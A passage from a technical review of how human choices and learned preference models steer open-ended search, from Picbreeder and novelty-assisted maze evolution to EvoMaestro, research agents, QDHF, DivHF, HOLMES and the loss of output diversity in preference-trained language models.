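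By August 2010 the site held over 7,500 published images, the result of more than 155,000 selections, and 88.1% of the images had branched from another. The average session that produced a published image lasted 20.31 generations, about what Takagi's estimate would predict. But the average image came from 151.16 generations of breeding, spread over nearly ten earlier sessions. Branching therefore allowed breeding to continue after individual users tired. The site closed in about 2016, and *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* uses a dataset of 9,758 of its published images with their ancestry.

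The evidence that longer lineages produced better pictures is weaker. Secretan and colleagues point out that 98.03% of the 763 top-rated images took more than 20 generations, which is beyond what one person usually reaches. However, these images averaged 153.92 generations, almost the same as images in general. Networks reliably gained parts with more generations, but the correlation between an image's total generations and its average rating was only 0.088.

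The ratings offer some evidence on what an archive should keep. A top-rated image had 0.37 top-rated children on average, compared with 0.09 for images overall, so promoting popular images made sense. But most top-rated images had parents that were not top-rated, and the site would have lost those parents if it had deleted everything unpopular. It kept every published image, and its front page showed eight at random on each visit.

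A few users did most of the work on Picbreeder, while most visitors only looked at the images. Ten users, about 2% of those registered, published more than half of the top-rated images, and one user published over 2,500 images. Picbreeder had no way to pay anyone, so it depended on a small group who enjoyed breeding pictures. An operator whose system produces compiler optimisations may not find such volunteers.

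Stanley, one of Picbreeder's creators, recalls in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that he found a car on the site without expecting or looking for one. He had branched from another user's alien face because he wanted more alien faces. As he bred it, the alien's eyes moved down the picture and turned into wheels. He would never have chosen the alien as a step towards a car, and he would not have bred the alien himself, so the discovery also depended on that user liking aliens enough to publish one.

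Stanley had an aim when he started, and he was free to drop it when something better appeared. His story therefore supports something narrower than his conclusion that people can only find things by not looking for them. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* records similar changes in the published ancestors of a picture of a car that users bred, which run from a face to an eye to a frog. Nobody had to foresee the car, since each user needed only a reason to like the picture in front of them.

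### Letting the machine look for options

A Picbreeder user sees only the immediate offspring of the chosen parents, which may look much alike. In 2013, Woolley and Stanley addressed this by having the machine explore further between human choices. They called the method novelty-assisted interactive evolution and tested it on the mazes in which novelty search had outperformed searching directly for the goal.

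The screen shows 12 robots as trails on a map of the maze. The user selects one or more, then presses one of three buttons. "Step" breeds a single new generation, as in ordinary interactive evolution. "Optimize" starts an automatic search for the goal from the selected robots, which is useful once a robot is close and the score is no longer misleading. "Novelty" starts a novelty search in the background.

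That background search begins with 250 variants of the selected robots and measures novelty against the whole session, including the user's own steps. It runs until it has found enough novel robots to fill the screen, and the system can lower the novelty threshold if this takes too long. The user then sees these robots, most novel first, as options for continuing the search. Many are several generations away from the robots the user selected.

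Six people who knew evolutionary algorithms, none of them an author, each solved both mazes five times. For each method, the table gives the number of robots tested before one reached the goal, averaged over 30 runs.

| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Person with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Reward for passing waypoints on the route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
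| Reward for closeness to the goal | 55,066 | only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |

Users made about 30 choices per solution. They pressed Novelty more often than any other button, 48% of the time in the medium maze and 59% in the hard one. The networks they bred were also much simpler, averaging half a hidden neuron or less, compared with about three for the automatic methods.

An obvious objection is that the users could see the way through the maze, and the robots could not. Woolley and Stanley added the waypoint condition to test this. It gives the algorithm the route through the score

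$$f = n + (1 - d)$$

where $n$ is the number of waypoints a robot has reached and $d$ is the remaining distance to the next one, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A robot that has passed three waypoints and covered a quarter of the way to the fourth scores 3.25. Even with this information, the search tested more than three times as many robots as the human-guided one.

Knowing the route therefore doesn't explain the whole advantage. Woolley and Stanley think that people also notice signs such as needless loops or a jerky path, which would be hard to write into a score. This is plausible, but they didn't test which signs their users relied on. The users also knew where the robot had to end up and could quickly read its trail on a map. The experiment shows that human choices can speed up a search for a known goal when the results are easy to see, but it is weaker evidence about search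 with no goal.

The value of needing fewer tests also depends on whether tests or people's time is scarcer. Each human choice replaced roughly 500 tests in the medium maze and 800 in the hard one. Users spent about five minutes on a medium maze and seven on a hard one, while novelty search alone took about 14 and 23 minutes of unattended computing. Few people would spend five minutes of their own time to shorten a computer run by nine minutes. If each test were a laboratory experiment or a long training run, making 30 choices would take little time by comparison.

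Continuous feedback takes more effort. Scurto, Van Kerrebroeck and colleagues (2019), in *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration*, built an agent that explores the settings of a sound synthesiser while a sound designer listens. The agent moves one setting up or down at a time, and the designer gives it positive or negative feedback as it goes. Designers gave 235 such signals per session on average, with wide variation between users. This is more than the maze users' 30 choices, probably partly because people can scan a dozen pictures at a glance but have to hear sounds one after another.

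### Steering programs that language models write

Programs are even harder to judge at a glance. Systems such as AlphaEvolve produce hundreds of them, each with its own code, score and error log. These systems usually run without interruption once started. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) is meant to let experts understand and redirect a run while it is under way.

They began by interviewing eight engineers and researchers for about an hour each. The participants explored a run of 50 programs in ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind. They found its interface overwhelming, and it didn't show the idea behind each program, which was what they most wanted to know. One co-author who had used ShinkaEvolve extensively would paste code into ChatGPT to find out what the code was meant to do, and kept track of scores by hand. Several participants wanted to choose which programs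 the system should continue from. They also wanted something between full automation and full manual control, such as checkpoints where they could step in. One participant doubted that people should merge programs at all, because this might defeat the purpose of evolution.

EvoMaestro gives the user four kinds of control. With Suggest, the user picks a program as the next parent and writes guidance in ordinary language, which the system adds to the language model's prompt. The system also drafts a suggestion that the user can edit or ignore. Merge combines two programs, and the system recommends pairs that score well but work differently. Ban prevents a program from becoming a parent again. The pacing control sets whether the search runs freely (Auto), pauses between generations (Wait), or produces one program at a time (Manual).

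Suggest lets the user introduce an idea that no program in the archive contains, which choosing parents cannot do. Ban is the riskiest of the four actions. A banned program stays in the database but can have no further descendants, so banning a stepping stone affects the search much as deleting it would.

The system also flags programs for the user to look at, by default any that score at least 15% higher than their parent. A program that scores 150 isn't flagged if its parent scored 149. Flags only change what the interface highlights. They don't affect scores, which programs the system keeps or which become parents, so a badly chosen threshold wastes the user's attention but doesn't distort the search. Users can change the threshold or replace the rule, for example with one that flags programs unlike the others.

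The co-author, a PhD student in theoretical computer science, then used EvoMaestro for about 16 hours over seven days. His task, from a programming contest, involved routing traffic through a large computing cluster. The system first produced 92 programs by itself, and the best scored about 44,000. He noticed that the top programs used at most 20 of the 50 seconds they were allowed, so he suggested that the best one keep searching until just before the limit, which raised the score to 44,500. He then merged the earlier program with one that used a complementary method, and the result scored 45,000. He also banned a program whose lineage had become complicated for little gain. After more than 200 programs, the best score was 45,800.

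This shows how an expert can use the controls, but not how much the controls helped. Nobody ran the same search for as long without him, and the search had reached most of its final score before he intervened. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that, as a co-author, he was unusually motivated. The default flag's 15% threshold suits the early part of a search, when large jumps are common, but would miss the gains that mattered here. His first suggestion raised the score by about 1%, and the whole improvement after the automatic phase was about 4%.

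In a separate study, 12 people used both EvoMaestro and the ShinkaEvolve interface for 25 minutes each. They rated EvoMaestro higher on all eight questions that applied to both systems. On a standard workload questionnaire, where lower is better, the median was 3.08 for EvoMaestro and 4.25 for ShinkaEvolve. Frustration fell the most, while participants' ratings of their effort and success did not differ. Participants found it slightly easier to see where to intervene than to intervene effectively.

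Liang and colleagues state that the comparison did not measure the quality of the final programs. This would hardly have been possible, because participants with the ShinkaEvolve interface had no controls and only wrote down what they would have liked to do. Some participants said that being able to intervene made them trust the system more, but that trust may be unwarranted, since no one knows whether the interventions improve the results.

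### Whether steering improves research

Research agents, which propose hypotheses, run experiments and write papers, provide more direct evidence. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared seven levels of human involvement in a system that turns a machine-learning question into a finished paper in 23 stages. They ran each level on the same ten topics and rated the valid papers from 1 to 10, accepting those that scored at least 5.

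| Human involvement | Valid papers, of 10 | Mean quality | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Six selected decisions | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Approval at every stage | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |
| Three decisions up to the experiment's design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Three decisions from the analysis onwards | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |

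The six selected decisions included choosing the hypothesis, reviewing the experiment's design and drafting the paper. Intervening at these points worked far better than leaving the system alone, and better than approving every stage. Liu and colleagues suggest that routine approvals add noise but no information. Ten topics are too few to settle this, and it is not obvious why approving an unimportant stage should make a paper worse. Liu and colleagues also report the number of interventions for the selected decisions inconsistently, as both 6 and 19.

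Early and late advice fixed different problems. On one topic, early advice made an experiment feasible by cutting it from 240 combinations of conditions to 60. A feasible experiment can still lead to a paper that claims too much, and late advice corrected this by bringing the claims into line with the measurements. Late advice also led to some of the best individual papers, but it could not supply results that were missing because of an earlier failure.

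Human advice led to a better paper on cross-validation, a way of estimating how well a model will perform on new data. Without human input, the system compared eight versions of the method, measured zero bias for all of them, and wrote the paper anyway. The paper passed the system's automatic check for invented numbers because the zeros were real measurements. In the guided run, a person advised the system to check whether the versions produced different outcomes. The resulting paper reported real differences and stated its limitations.

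*Agon* (2026), which describes another research system, points out that Liu and colleagues inserted scripted expert interventions at fixed stages, so the advice did not come from someone watching the run. Their experiment therefore estimates the value of good advice that arrives at the right moment. A real supervisor must first notice that something is wrong, and may be tired, distracted or mistaken.

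Two other results from Liu and colleagues make the benefit look smaller. On 25 topics judged only on the experiments, guidance at the selected decisions raised the score modestly, from 0.596 to 0.648. And when the system ran each of the ten topics three times without human help and kept the best paper, mean quality rose to 5.62, higher than with approval at every stage, although only three papers met the standard for acceptance. Picking the best of three runs inflates the average, but the result suggests that extra computing can replace some routine supervision.

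*PaperClaw* (2026) reports no gain from human steering in its one comparison of finished papers. A paper the system wrote alone and one it wrote with steering both scored 7.0. The papers were on different topics, and a single language model graded them, so the tie is weak evidence that steering makes no difference. A third draft, from an autonomous run that had stalled without producing measurements, scored 3.0. *PaperClaw* infers that steering matters most when a run stalls. This fits the cross-validation example, but a person has to recognise the stall before they can help.

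Google's Co-Scientist has better laboratory evidence but no controlled test of steering. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of language-model agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Scientists set the goal and its constraints in ordinary language. While the system works, they can add their own hypotheses or comment on the ones it has produced.

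On 15 biomedical problems, experts gave the system their own best guesses to develop. The developed versions at first improved at the same rate as the hypotheses the system had generated by itself, and later overtook them. Improvement was measured by Elo rating, which ranks hypotheses by their wins and losses against each other, as in chess. Because the system judged those contests, the result is weaker evidence for human input than an independent measure would provide. Gottweis and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

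The team also asked the system for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists read 30 top-ranked proposals, and the team chose five drugs to test on cells. Three reduced the cells' viability. In another run, the system worked without expert feedback and proposed only drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence for this disease. Experts selected three of these, and one, KIRA6, was active against several types of leukaemia cell.

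The difference between three out of five and one out of three doesn't measure what the feedback added, because the second task was harder, the numbers are tiny, and experts chose the drugs both times. Having oncologists choose was sensible, since laboratory tests are slow and expensive, but these experiments can't separate the quality of their choices from the quality of the list they chose from. That would require also testing a random sample of the proposals they passed over.

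### What an intervention costs and what it can change

These systems measure human effort in different ways, so only a rough comparison is possible.

| Intervention | Human effort | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing parents on Picbreeder | One selection from 15 images, about 20 times a session | Which existing images have descendants |
| Choosing parents, with novelty search in between | About 30 choices in 5 to 7 minutes | Where the search looks next, and by which method |
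| Live feedback on sounds | About 235 signals a session | How the agent adjusts the sound from moment to moment |
| Suggest, Merge and Ban in EvoMaestro | About 16 hours for just over 200 programs | Which ideas enter, combine or stop spreading |
| Advice to a research agent | 6 selected decisions, or 19 interventions by another count | The hypothesis, the experiment and the final claims |
| Choosing Co-Scientist's drugs for testing | Reviewing 30 proposals | Which hypotheses get laboratory evidence |

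The number of decisions a person makes is a poor measure of the effort involved. In the mazes, a person made one choice for every 220 to 230 robots the machine tested. EvoMaestro's co-author spent nearly five minutes per program the system produced, even though he looked closely at only some. The difference is mostly in how long an artefact takes to understand. Producing more programs between choices would not have helped him much unless the system also made them easier to read.

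People who intervene by choosing among artefacts are limited to what the system has already made. They can ask for something new in a written suggestion, but this relies on the expert already knowing something useful. The advice to use the full 50 seconds worked because the expert understood the task and a score confirmed the gain within minutes. In a search without a score, an operator might wait many generations to learn whether a suggestion had helped, and by then the population would have changed for other reasons as well.

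Human intervention also requires someone to be available when a decision matters. Liu and colleagues' system pauses when its estimated uncertainty is high, and more often at stages where the researcher has frequently overruled it, so the researcher doesn't have to watch everything. But it may fail to pause in cases like the cross-validation paper, where the run finished normally and passed its numerical check, leaving little to raise the estimated uncertainty.

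Most of these interventions affect one lineage or one run and are then lost. Liu and colleagues' system is a partial exception, since it turns feedback from its checkpoints into written lessons for later runs. By default, a lesson's weight halves every 30 days. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a robot-navigation research loop that goes further by sending every decision about direction to a stored model of one researcher's taste. Picbreeder had no such mechanism, and its users made more than 155,000 selections without changing how the program mutated its images.

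## Learning from human comparisons what to vary and what to keep

A system can get more out of each human choice by using it to train a model that predicts later choices. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested this for open-ended search in 2020, because having people make every selection would cost too much at scale. Researchers had already used models of human preferences to train agents in simulated worlds, but nobody knew whether such models could also guide a search without a fixed goal.

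### Turning choices into a score

Most people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give each a mark. A preference model therefore learns from pairs. It assigns each artefact $x$ a score $r(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts two scores into the probability that a person will choose $A$ over $B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

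If $A$ scores 2 and $B$ scores 1, the predicted chance of choosing $A$ is about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

over all the answers collected. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose $A$ and 1.31 if they chose $B$, so an answer that contradicts the current scores changes them more. A neural network computes $r$ from the artefact itself, which lets the model score artefacts that nobody has compared. For a robot's movements, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, add up a score for every moment of a short clip and compare the totals.

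Such a score ranks artefacts but doesn't describe how they differ. Suppose two nearly identical mountain scenes score 8.1 and 8.0, and a seascape scores 7. A search that keeps the two highest-scoring pictures would keep both mountains. MAP-Elites would keep one mountain and the seascape if the user had chosen grid features that separate mountains from seascapes.

### Learning the axes of the archive

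*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) learns those features from people instead. In its method, QDHF, people see three artefacts and judge whether the second or the third is more like the first. Their answers don't show which artefact is best.

A fixed program first describes each artefact as a list of numbers, 512 of them for an image. A learned projection then reduces the list to two numbers, each a weighted sum of the originals. These two numbers, written $z$, are the artefact's position in the archive's grid. Training changes the weights so that artefacts people consider alike end up close together. If a person answers that artefact 1 is more like 2 than 3, the loss for that triplet is

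$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\big)$$

where $D$ is distance and $m$ is a margin by which the more similar artefact should be closer.

For example, suppose pictures of a bear differ in only two features, how far to the right the bear stands and how wet the landscape is. At first, the projection plots one against the other. Picture 1 is at (0, 0). Picture 2 has the same forest with the bear further right, at (3, 0). Picture 3 has the bear in its original place but beside a lake, at (0, 2). The person answers that picture 2 is more like picture 1 than picture 3 is. With a margin of 1, the loss is $1 + 3 - 2 = 2$, because the plot puts picture 3 closer to picture 1. If training divides the first coordinate by 3 and multiplies the second by 1.5, pictures 2 and 3 move to (1, 0) and (0, 3). Now $1 + 1 - 3$ is negative, so the loss is 0 and this answer no longer changes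 the weights. The archive will then separate landscapes finely and the bear's position only coarsely.

MAP-Elites then runs as usual on the learned grid, keeping the artefact in each cell that scores highest on a separate measure of quality. The human answers in QDHF therefore determine only what the search varies.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. No person answered questions during any of the searches.

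| Task | Comparisons used | Who or what answered | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-jointed robot arm reaching many positions | 1,000 | A formula comparing positions of the arm's tip | Evenness of the joint angles |
| Robot reaching many places in a maze | 200 | A formula comparing the robot's final positions | Accumulated reward |
| Varied images for one text prompt | 10,000 | DreamSim, a model trained on about 20,000 triplets that people had labelled | Match between image and prompt, scored by the CLIP model |

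The arm search tried about 100,000 arm positions and the maze search about 200,000 controllers, so there was about one answer for every 100 positions and one for every 1,000 controllers.

For the arm and the maze, Ding and colleagues could compare the learned axes with hand-made ones, the true positions used to generate the simulated answers. They also tested AURORA, an unsupervised method that compresses data about each artefact into a few numbers without asking anyone what matters. The table gives the QD score, which is the total quality of the best artefacts from every cell of a grid with the true axes. It rises when the search fills more cells or improves what is in them.

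| Source of the axes | Arm, everything found | Arm, final archive | Maze, everything found | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA, best of four versions | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| QDHF, all answers collected at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| QDHF, answers collected in four rounds | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| Hand-made axes | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

When all the solutions found during the search are counted, QDHF with four rounds of answers nearly matched the hand-made axes on both tasks. Its final archives were much worse, and in the maze its archive scored no better than those of the other learned methods. The search found varied robots but discarded many of them, because its learned grid put robots that truly differed into the same cell.

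These two tasks were also easier than learning a person's taste. The numbers describing each arm were sines and cosines, and weighted sums of them give the exact position of the tip. The numbers describing each maze robot already included its final position. A correct projection therefore existed in both tasks, and the simulated judge always applied the same criterion. Two weighted sums may not be able to capture what a person notices about a picture.

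QDHF still worked with some wrong answers. When Ding and colleagues randomly reversed 5% of the arm labels, the score for everything found hardly changed. With 20% reversed, it fell to 62.6, still above the 54.5 achieved with perfect answers collected at the start. The final archive's score was more sensitive, falling from 56.4 to 35.4 with 20% reversed.

They also found that search performance on the arm closely followed how well the projection predicted answers it had not been trained on. An operator could therefore set aside some answers, check the predictions against them, and collect more answers if the predictions were poor.

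In the image task, QDHF produced pictures that matched the prompt about as well as the best of a large random sample and differed more from each other (a mean distance of 0.517 against 0.405). DreamSim measured that distance and had also supplied the labels, so a blind study with paid volunteers is better evidence. Over 100 prompts, with 50 judgements each, the volunteers found the QDHF images more diverse in 66.7% of answers and the random sample more diverse in 24.8%. They preferred the QDHF set in 58.4%. On prompts that combined two objects, such as a brown car and a red clock, QDHF also got the contents right more often (52.8% against 40.6%), probably because a more varied set is more likely to include a correct picture.

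People didn't always prefer the more varied images. For the prompt about an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most judges saw more diversity in the QDHF images, but more than half preferred the other set. For pictures of a city centre, QDHF found day and night scenes but little other variety, which Ding and colleagues attribute to DreamSim's failure to distinguish between cityscapes. Using DreamSim, which had learned from human judgments, in place of people made it practical to collect 10,000 answers, but it also limited the archive's variety to differences DreamSim could detect.

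### A different question and a different loss

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, developed much the same idea independently. The two groups posted their first versions eight days apart in October 2023. The method of Wang and colleagues, DivHF, also uses three artefacts, but asks which two are most alike and which two differ most. It then applies the Bradley-Terry formula to similarities instead of scores. If a person answers that 1 and 2 are the most alike and 1 and 3 the most different, training raises

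$$P = \frac{e^{\lambda s_{12}}}{e^{\lambda s_{12}} + e^{\lambda s_{13}}}$$

where $s_{12}$ is the similarity of the first two artefacts on the learned axes and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the formula reacts to differences. The triplet loss in QDHF stops at zero once the gap exceeds the margin, whereas this one continues to reward a wider gap, though less and less.

Wang and colleagues tested DivHF on four simulated walking robots, using a program to judge 25,000 triplets. The program compared how much of the time each foot touched the ground, a difference that matters if the robot has to keep walking after an injury. The table shows how often each method identified both the most similar and the most different pair in new triplets. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time.

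| Robot | Unsupervised axes | QDHF's loss | DivHF | DivHF's QD score, as a share of that with the true axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17% | 36% | 56% | 33% |
| Walker2D | 25% | 56% | 66% | 50% |
| Ant | 37% | 61% | 72% | 35% |
| Humanoid | 25% | 31% | 31% | 48% |

Without any answers, the learned axes for HalfCheetah reproduced the intended notion of difference no better than chance. DivHF's loss did at least as well as QDHF's on every robot, but Wang and colleagues tested QDHF's loss in their own set-up, which collected all the answers before the search. The test therefore compares the two losses without the repeated rounds of questions that helped QDHF most.

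In these results, higher prediction accuracy went with better search performance on average, but not in every case. On HalfCheetah, a simpler version of DivHF was right on only 35% of the triplets, compared with 56% for the full version, yet its QD score was 60% higher. Held-out accuracy can therefore show that axes are bad, but it isn't a reliable way to choose the best of several candidates.

Wang and colleagues found that performance fell when they used too few questions, and they list the large number needed as a limitation. Hussonnois and colleagues report collecting 1,400 comparisons of robot paths in an hour. At that rate, 25,000 answers would take about 18 hours and would cover only one robot and one notion of difference.

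### Choosing among several notions of difference

Both methods assume that one set of axes is enough. Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020) had already argued in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* that it is not, because what counts as an interesting difference depends on the observer. They worked with Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life in which simple local rules produce lifelike moving blobs, stripes and spirals.

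They first ran a search for diversity five times, each with a different way of describing the patterns. Each search found patterns that varied greatly by its own description but little by the other four. The search whose description was meant to capture textures in general found only vertical stripes of different widths. Those stripes counted as diverse under that description, so an operator who looked only at it would have thought the search a success.

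Their system, HOLMES, instead grows a tree of descriptions. It starts with one autoencoder, a network trained to compress each pattern into a few numbers and rebuild the pattern from them. When the rebuilding stops improving, HOLMES freezes that network, sorts the patterns into two clusters and gives each cluster a new autoencoder, which can reuse what the old one learned. Blobs and stripes can then be in different branches, each with its own axes. After 11 splits there are 23 networks, 12 of them at the ends of branches.

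After each split the search pauses, and the user looks at a few patterns from each branch and scores the branches they like. HOLMES then explores high-scoring branches more often. Within a branch, it picks a random target position, which may lie beyond anything found so far. It then takes the past pattern closest to that target and mutates the settings that produced it. Over 5,000 experiments, the user intervened only 11 times, with about six clicks each time.

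In the published tests, a program simulated the user's clicks, once preferring compact, self-contained patterns and once preferring spreading ones. A search with a single autoencoder found many kinds of compact pattern but few spreading ones, regardless of what a user might prefer. HOLMES without guidance found more of both than random exploration did, and guidance increased the variety of whichever kind the simulated user preferred.

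HOLMES needs so few clicks because the autoencoders learn the distinctions without help and the user only chooses among them. For the same reason, a user who cares about a difference that no branch represents cannot add it by clicking, whereas a QDHF user could teach it to the system through answers. Etcheverry and colleagues acknowledge that the tree is rigid, since HOLMES never moves the boundary between two branches after drawing it.

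Human answers may not be necessary for learning the axes. *AutoQD* (2025) learns them without labels, and on a simulated four-legged robot its QD score on expert-defined axes was 361, compared with 183 for a search that used hand-made axes and 19 for the better of two AURORA versions. AURORA's poor results are therefore weak evidence against unsupervised axes in general. But an expert's axes for a walking robot describe its physical behaviour, and an unsupervised method is less likely to find the distinctions an illustrator cares about.

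### Skills that people want a robot to have

In skill discovery, a robot learns a repertoire of behaviours without a task. Its reward is for making the behaviours differ from each other, which has the same drawback as novelty search in an open space. A humanoid might learn to deliver a glass of water by carrying it on its back. In their 2025 paper, Hussonnois and colleagues add a preference score to the reward:

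$$r = r_{\text{diversity}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{preference}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the trade-off. In a simulated room with four hazardous areas, skills learned at $\alpha = 0$ covered the whole room, including the hazards. As $\alpha$ rose, the skills became safer but covered less of the room. Nobody knows the right weight beforehand, and each new attempt would need more human answers, so Hussonnois and colleagues also trained one robot on a range of weights to let a user choose one afterwards.

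A controller then used the skills to reach random goals without being told where the hazards were. With skills learned from diversity alone, it reached 99.5% of goals at an average safety cost of 12.0. With skills learned from the combined reward, it reached 98.5% at a safety cost of 6.7. A method that put preferences first and diversity second had the lowest safety cost, 3.9, but it left the robot with too few skills to be useful, and only 68.9% of goals were reached.

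Preferences can also increase variety. In a second room, simulated judges preferred clips in which a box moved far from its starting place, and robots that learned from these judgements pushed the box to more places than robots rewarded for diversity alone. Most robot movements don't touch the box, so the preference for moving it directed the search toward movements that could differ in useful ways.

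Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, find that comparisons work poorly when people want many kinds of skill. Asking which of two clips shows the better jump is uninformative if neither contains a jump. They prove that the chance that a comparison is informative falls in proportion to the number of categories, while the chance for a simple label stays constant. Their newer method therefore asks people to label a clip with a category, such as running or jumping, or as irrelevant. It reserves an equal share of the robot's skills for each category, because otherwise the robot would learn only the easy ones.

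In a test where the robot had to reach between 2 and 16 sectors of a room, the comparison-based method began to miss sectors once there were four, while the label-based method covered them much more evenly. The choice of clips to show also mattered. With random clips, 2% of the labels for a one-legged hopping robot and 15% for a four-legged one fell into any relevant category. When the system used its own predictions to pick a balanced set, more than half of the labels fell into one.

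Nearly all these labels were again simulated, except in one test in the simple room, for which Hussonnois and colleagues gave 400 labels themselves in about 20 minutes. The resulting skills looked much like those from simulated labels, but the real and simulated labels disagreed 30% of the time, partly because people and the program differed in how they treated paths that ended just outside a target. Ding and colleagues tested noise only up to 20%. Random errors are also easier to average out than a consistent difference between what a formula measures and what a person sees, so results with simulated judges probably overstate how well these methods would work with real ones.

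The label-based method fixes the number of relevant categories in advance and treats anything outside them as irrelevant. This is sensible for a robot that has to behave well, but an open-ended system is supposed to produce things that no one has a category for yet.

*Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, 2025) presents another approach, which avoids collecting labels. It uses a large pretrained model to score the robot's situations according to a stated human intention, then adjusts the reward for diversity using those scores. Earlier methods taught a simulated cheetah to roll in every direction, which is diverse but not what people want. The adjusted reward eliminated the rolling.

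### When the artefacts outgrow the labels

At the start of a search most artefacts are poor, and comparisons between them may not cover the differences that matter later. The clearest evidence comes from QDHF, whose searches found more when the same number of answers came in four rounds instead of all at the start. In the maze, searches using axes learned only from early answers did worse than AURORA, which used no answers.

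Axes learned without supervision have the same problem. When Etcheverry and colleagues kept training a single autoencoder throughout the search, its features stopped changing after about 200 of the 5,000 patterns, although the search kept finding new kinds of pattern. Hussonnois and colleagues wait to ask people the first questions until the robot has learned to move coherently, because people's answers about clips from early training give little information about what they want.

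The obvious remedy is to ask people for new comparisons, but QDHF's schedule only works for a search with a known length. QDHF collects comparisons at the start and after 10%, 25% and 50% of the run, then keeps the axes fixed for the second half. In a search with no end, an operator could instead ask a few questions about recent artefacts from time to time and start a new round whenever the projection predicts the answers badly. People would then do most of the comparing when the artefacts change, instead of at set times. None of these experiments tested such a rule.

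New axes also rearrange the archive. Two artefacts from different cells may land in the same one, and MAP-Elites then keeps only the better one. If people's later answers no longer reflect a difference they once noticed, the search can lose stepping stones that depended on it. Saving a copy of every artefact separately from the active archive would make such losses reversible, but would require more storage.

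### How training on preferences narrows variety

Many newer open-ended systems use language models to write the variants that the search selects from. Developers usually train these models on human preferences, and a model that has become repetitive will limit the search before any artefact reaches the archive.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) traces part of the problem to the training objective. Preference training usually maximises the learned score minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. The ideal result is a model that produces $x$ with probability

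$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Suppose 60% of people prefer one ending to a story, 40% prefer another, and the original model wrote both equally often. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the scores differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, so the odds in favour of the first ending are 1.5 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, training raises these odds to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the model writes the majority's ending 98% of the time. Nothing went wrong in learning the preferences, which the score represents exactly.

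The proposed remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the penalty into two parts with separate weights, one that rewards varied output and one that keeps the model close to the original. In the example, a weight of 1 on variety would restore the 60–40 split. A higher weight would increase variety but also make the model produce more of what nearly everyone dislikes.

This mechanism explains only some of the loss. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured variety after each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of language models with publicly released intermediate versions. The study generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's variety.

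| Version | Imitating example answers | Training on preferences | Training on automatically checked results | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of variety came from imitation, before any training on preferences. The Think version learned from the answers of only two other models, which Karouzos and colleagues suggest is the reason. Preference training removed much more variety from Instruct, which had more left, than from Think. An operator who changed only the preference stage would have recovered little of Think's loss and perhaps a third of Instruct's.

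Some of the lost variety had no value because it came from mistakes that the model had stopped making. Reduced variety among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the loss on one set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following instructions.

In story writing, both fully trained versions beat the original model in more than 97% of comparisons judged by a language model, but the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The Think version's wording became more varied during that training, so a search that measured novelty by vocabulary would have recorded an improvement. RL-Zero's stories kept nearly all of the original variety but won only about half of the comparisons.

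People's own judgements add another bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to prefer typical text, meaning text to which the original model already gave a high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. A perfect model of their preferences would reproduce this bias, and collecting more judgements would not remove it. The paper also finds that narrowing isn't inevitable. Some models are more varied than the human texts they should resemble, and fine-tuning on examples can correct both too little and too much variety.

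Preference models can also learn to favor features that people don't want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined superficial features of text and found that they correlated positively with the models' preferences (0.36 on average) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12). A search that used such a model to measure quality would select for those features in every generation.

Using a preference model only within the cells of an archive limits the damage, because a conventional seascape can then replace other seascapes but not mountains. A conventional artefact can still replace an odd one in the same cell. On Picbreeder, the eyes of an alien face became the wheels of a car. That face would probably have shared a cell with more ordinary faces, and a score that favours typical faces might have removed it before anyone noticed that it could become a car.

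## Language models as judges of what is interesting

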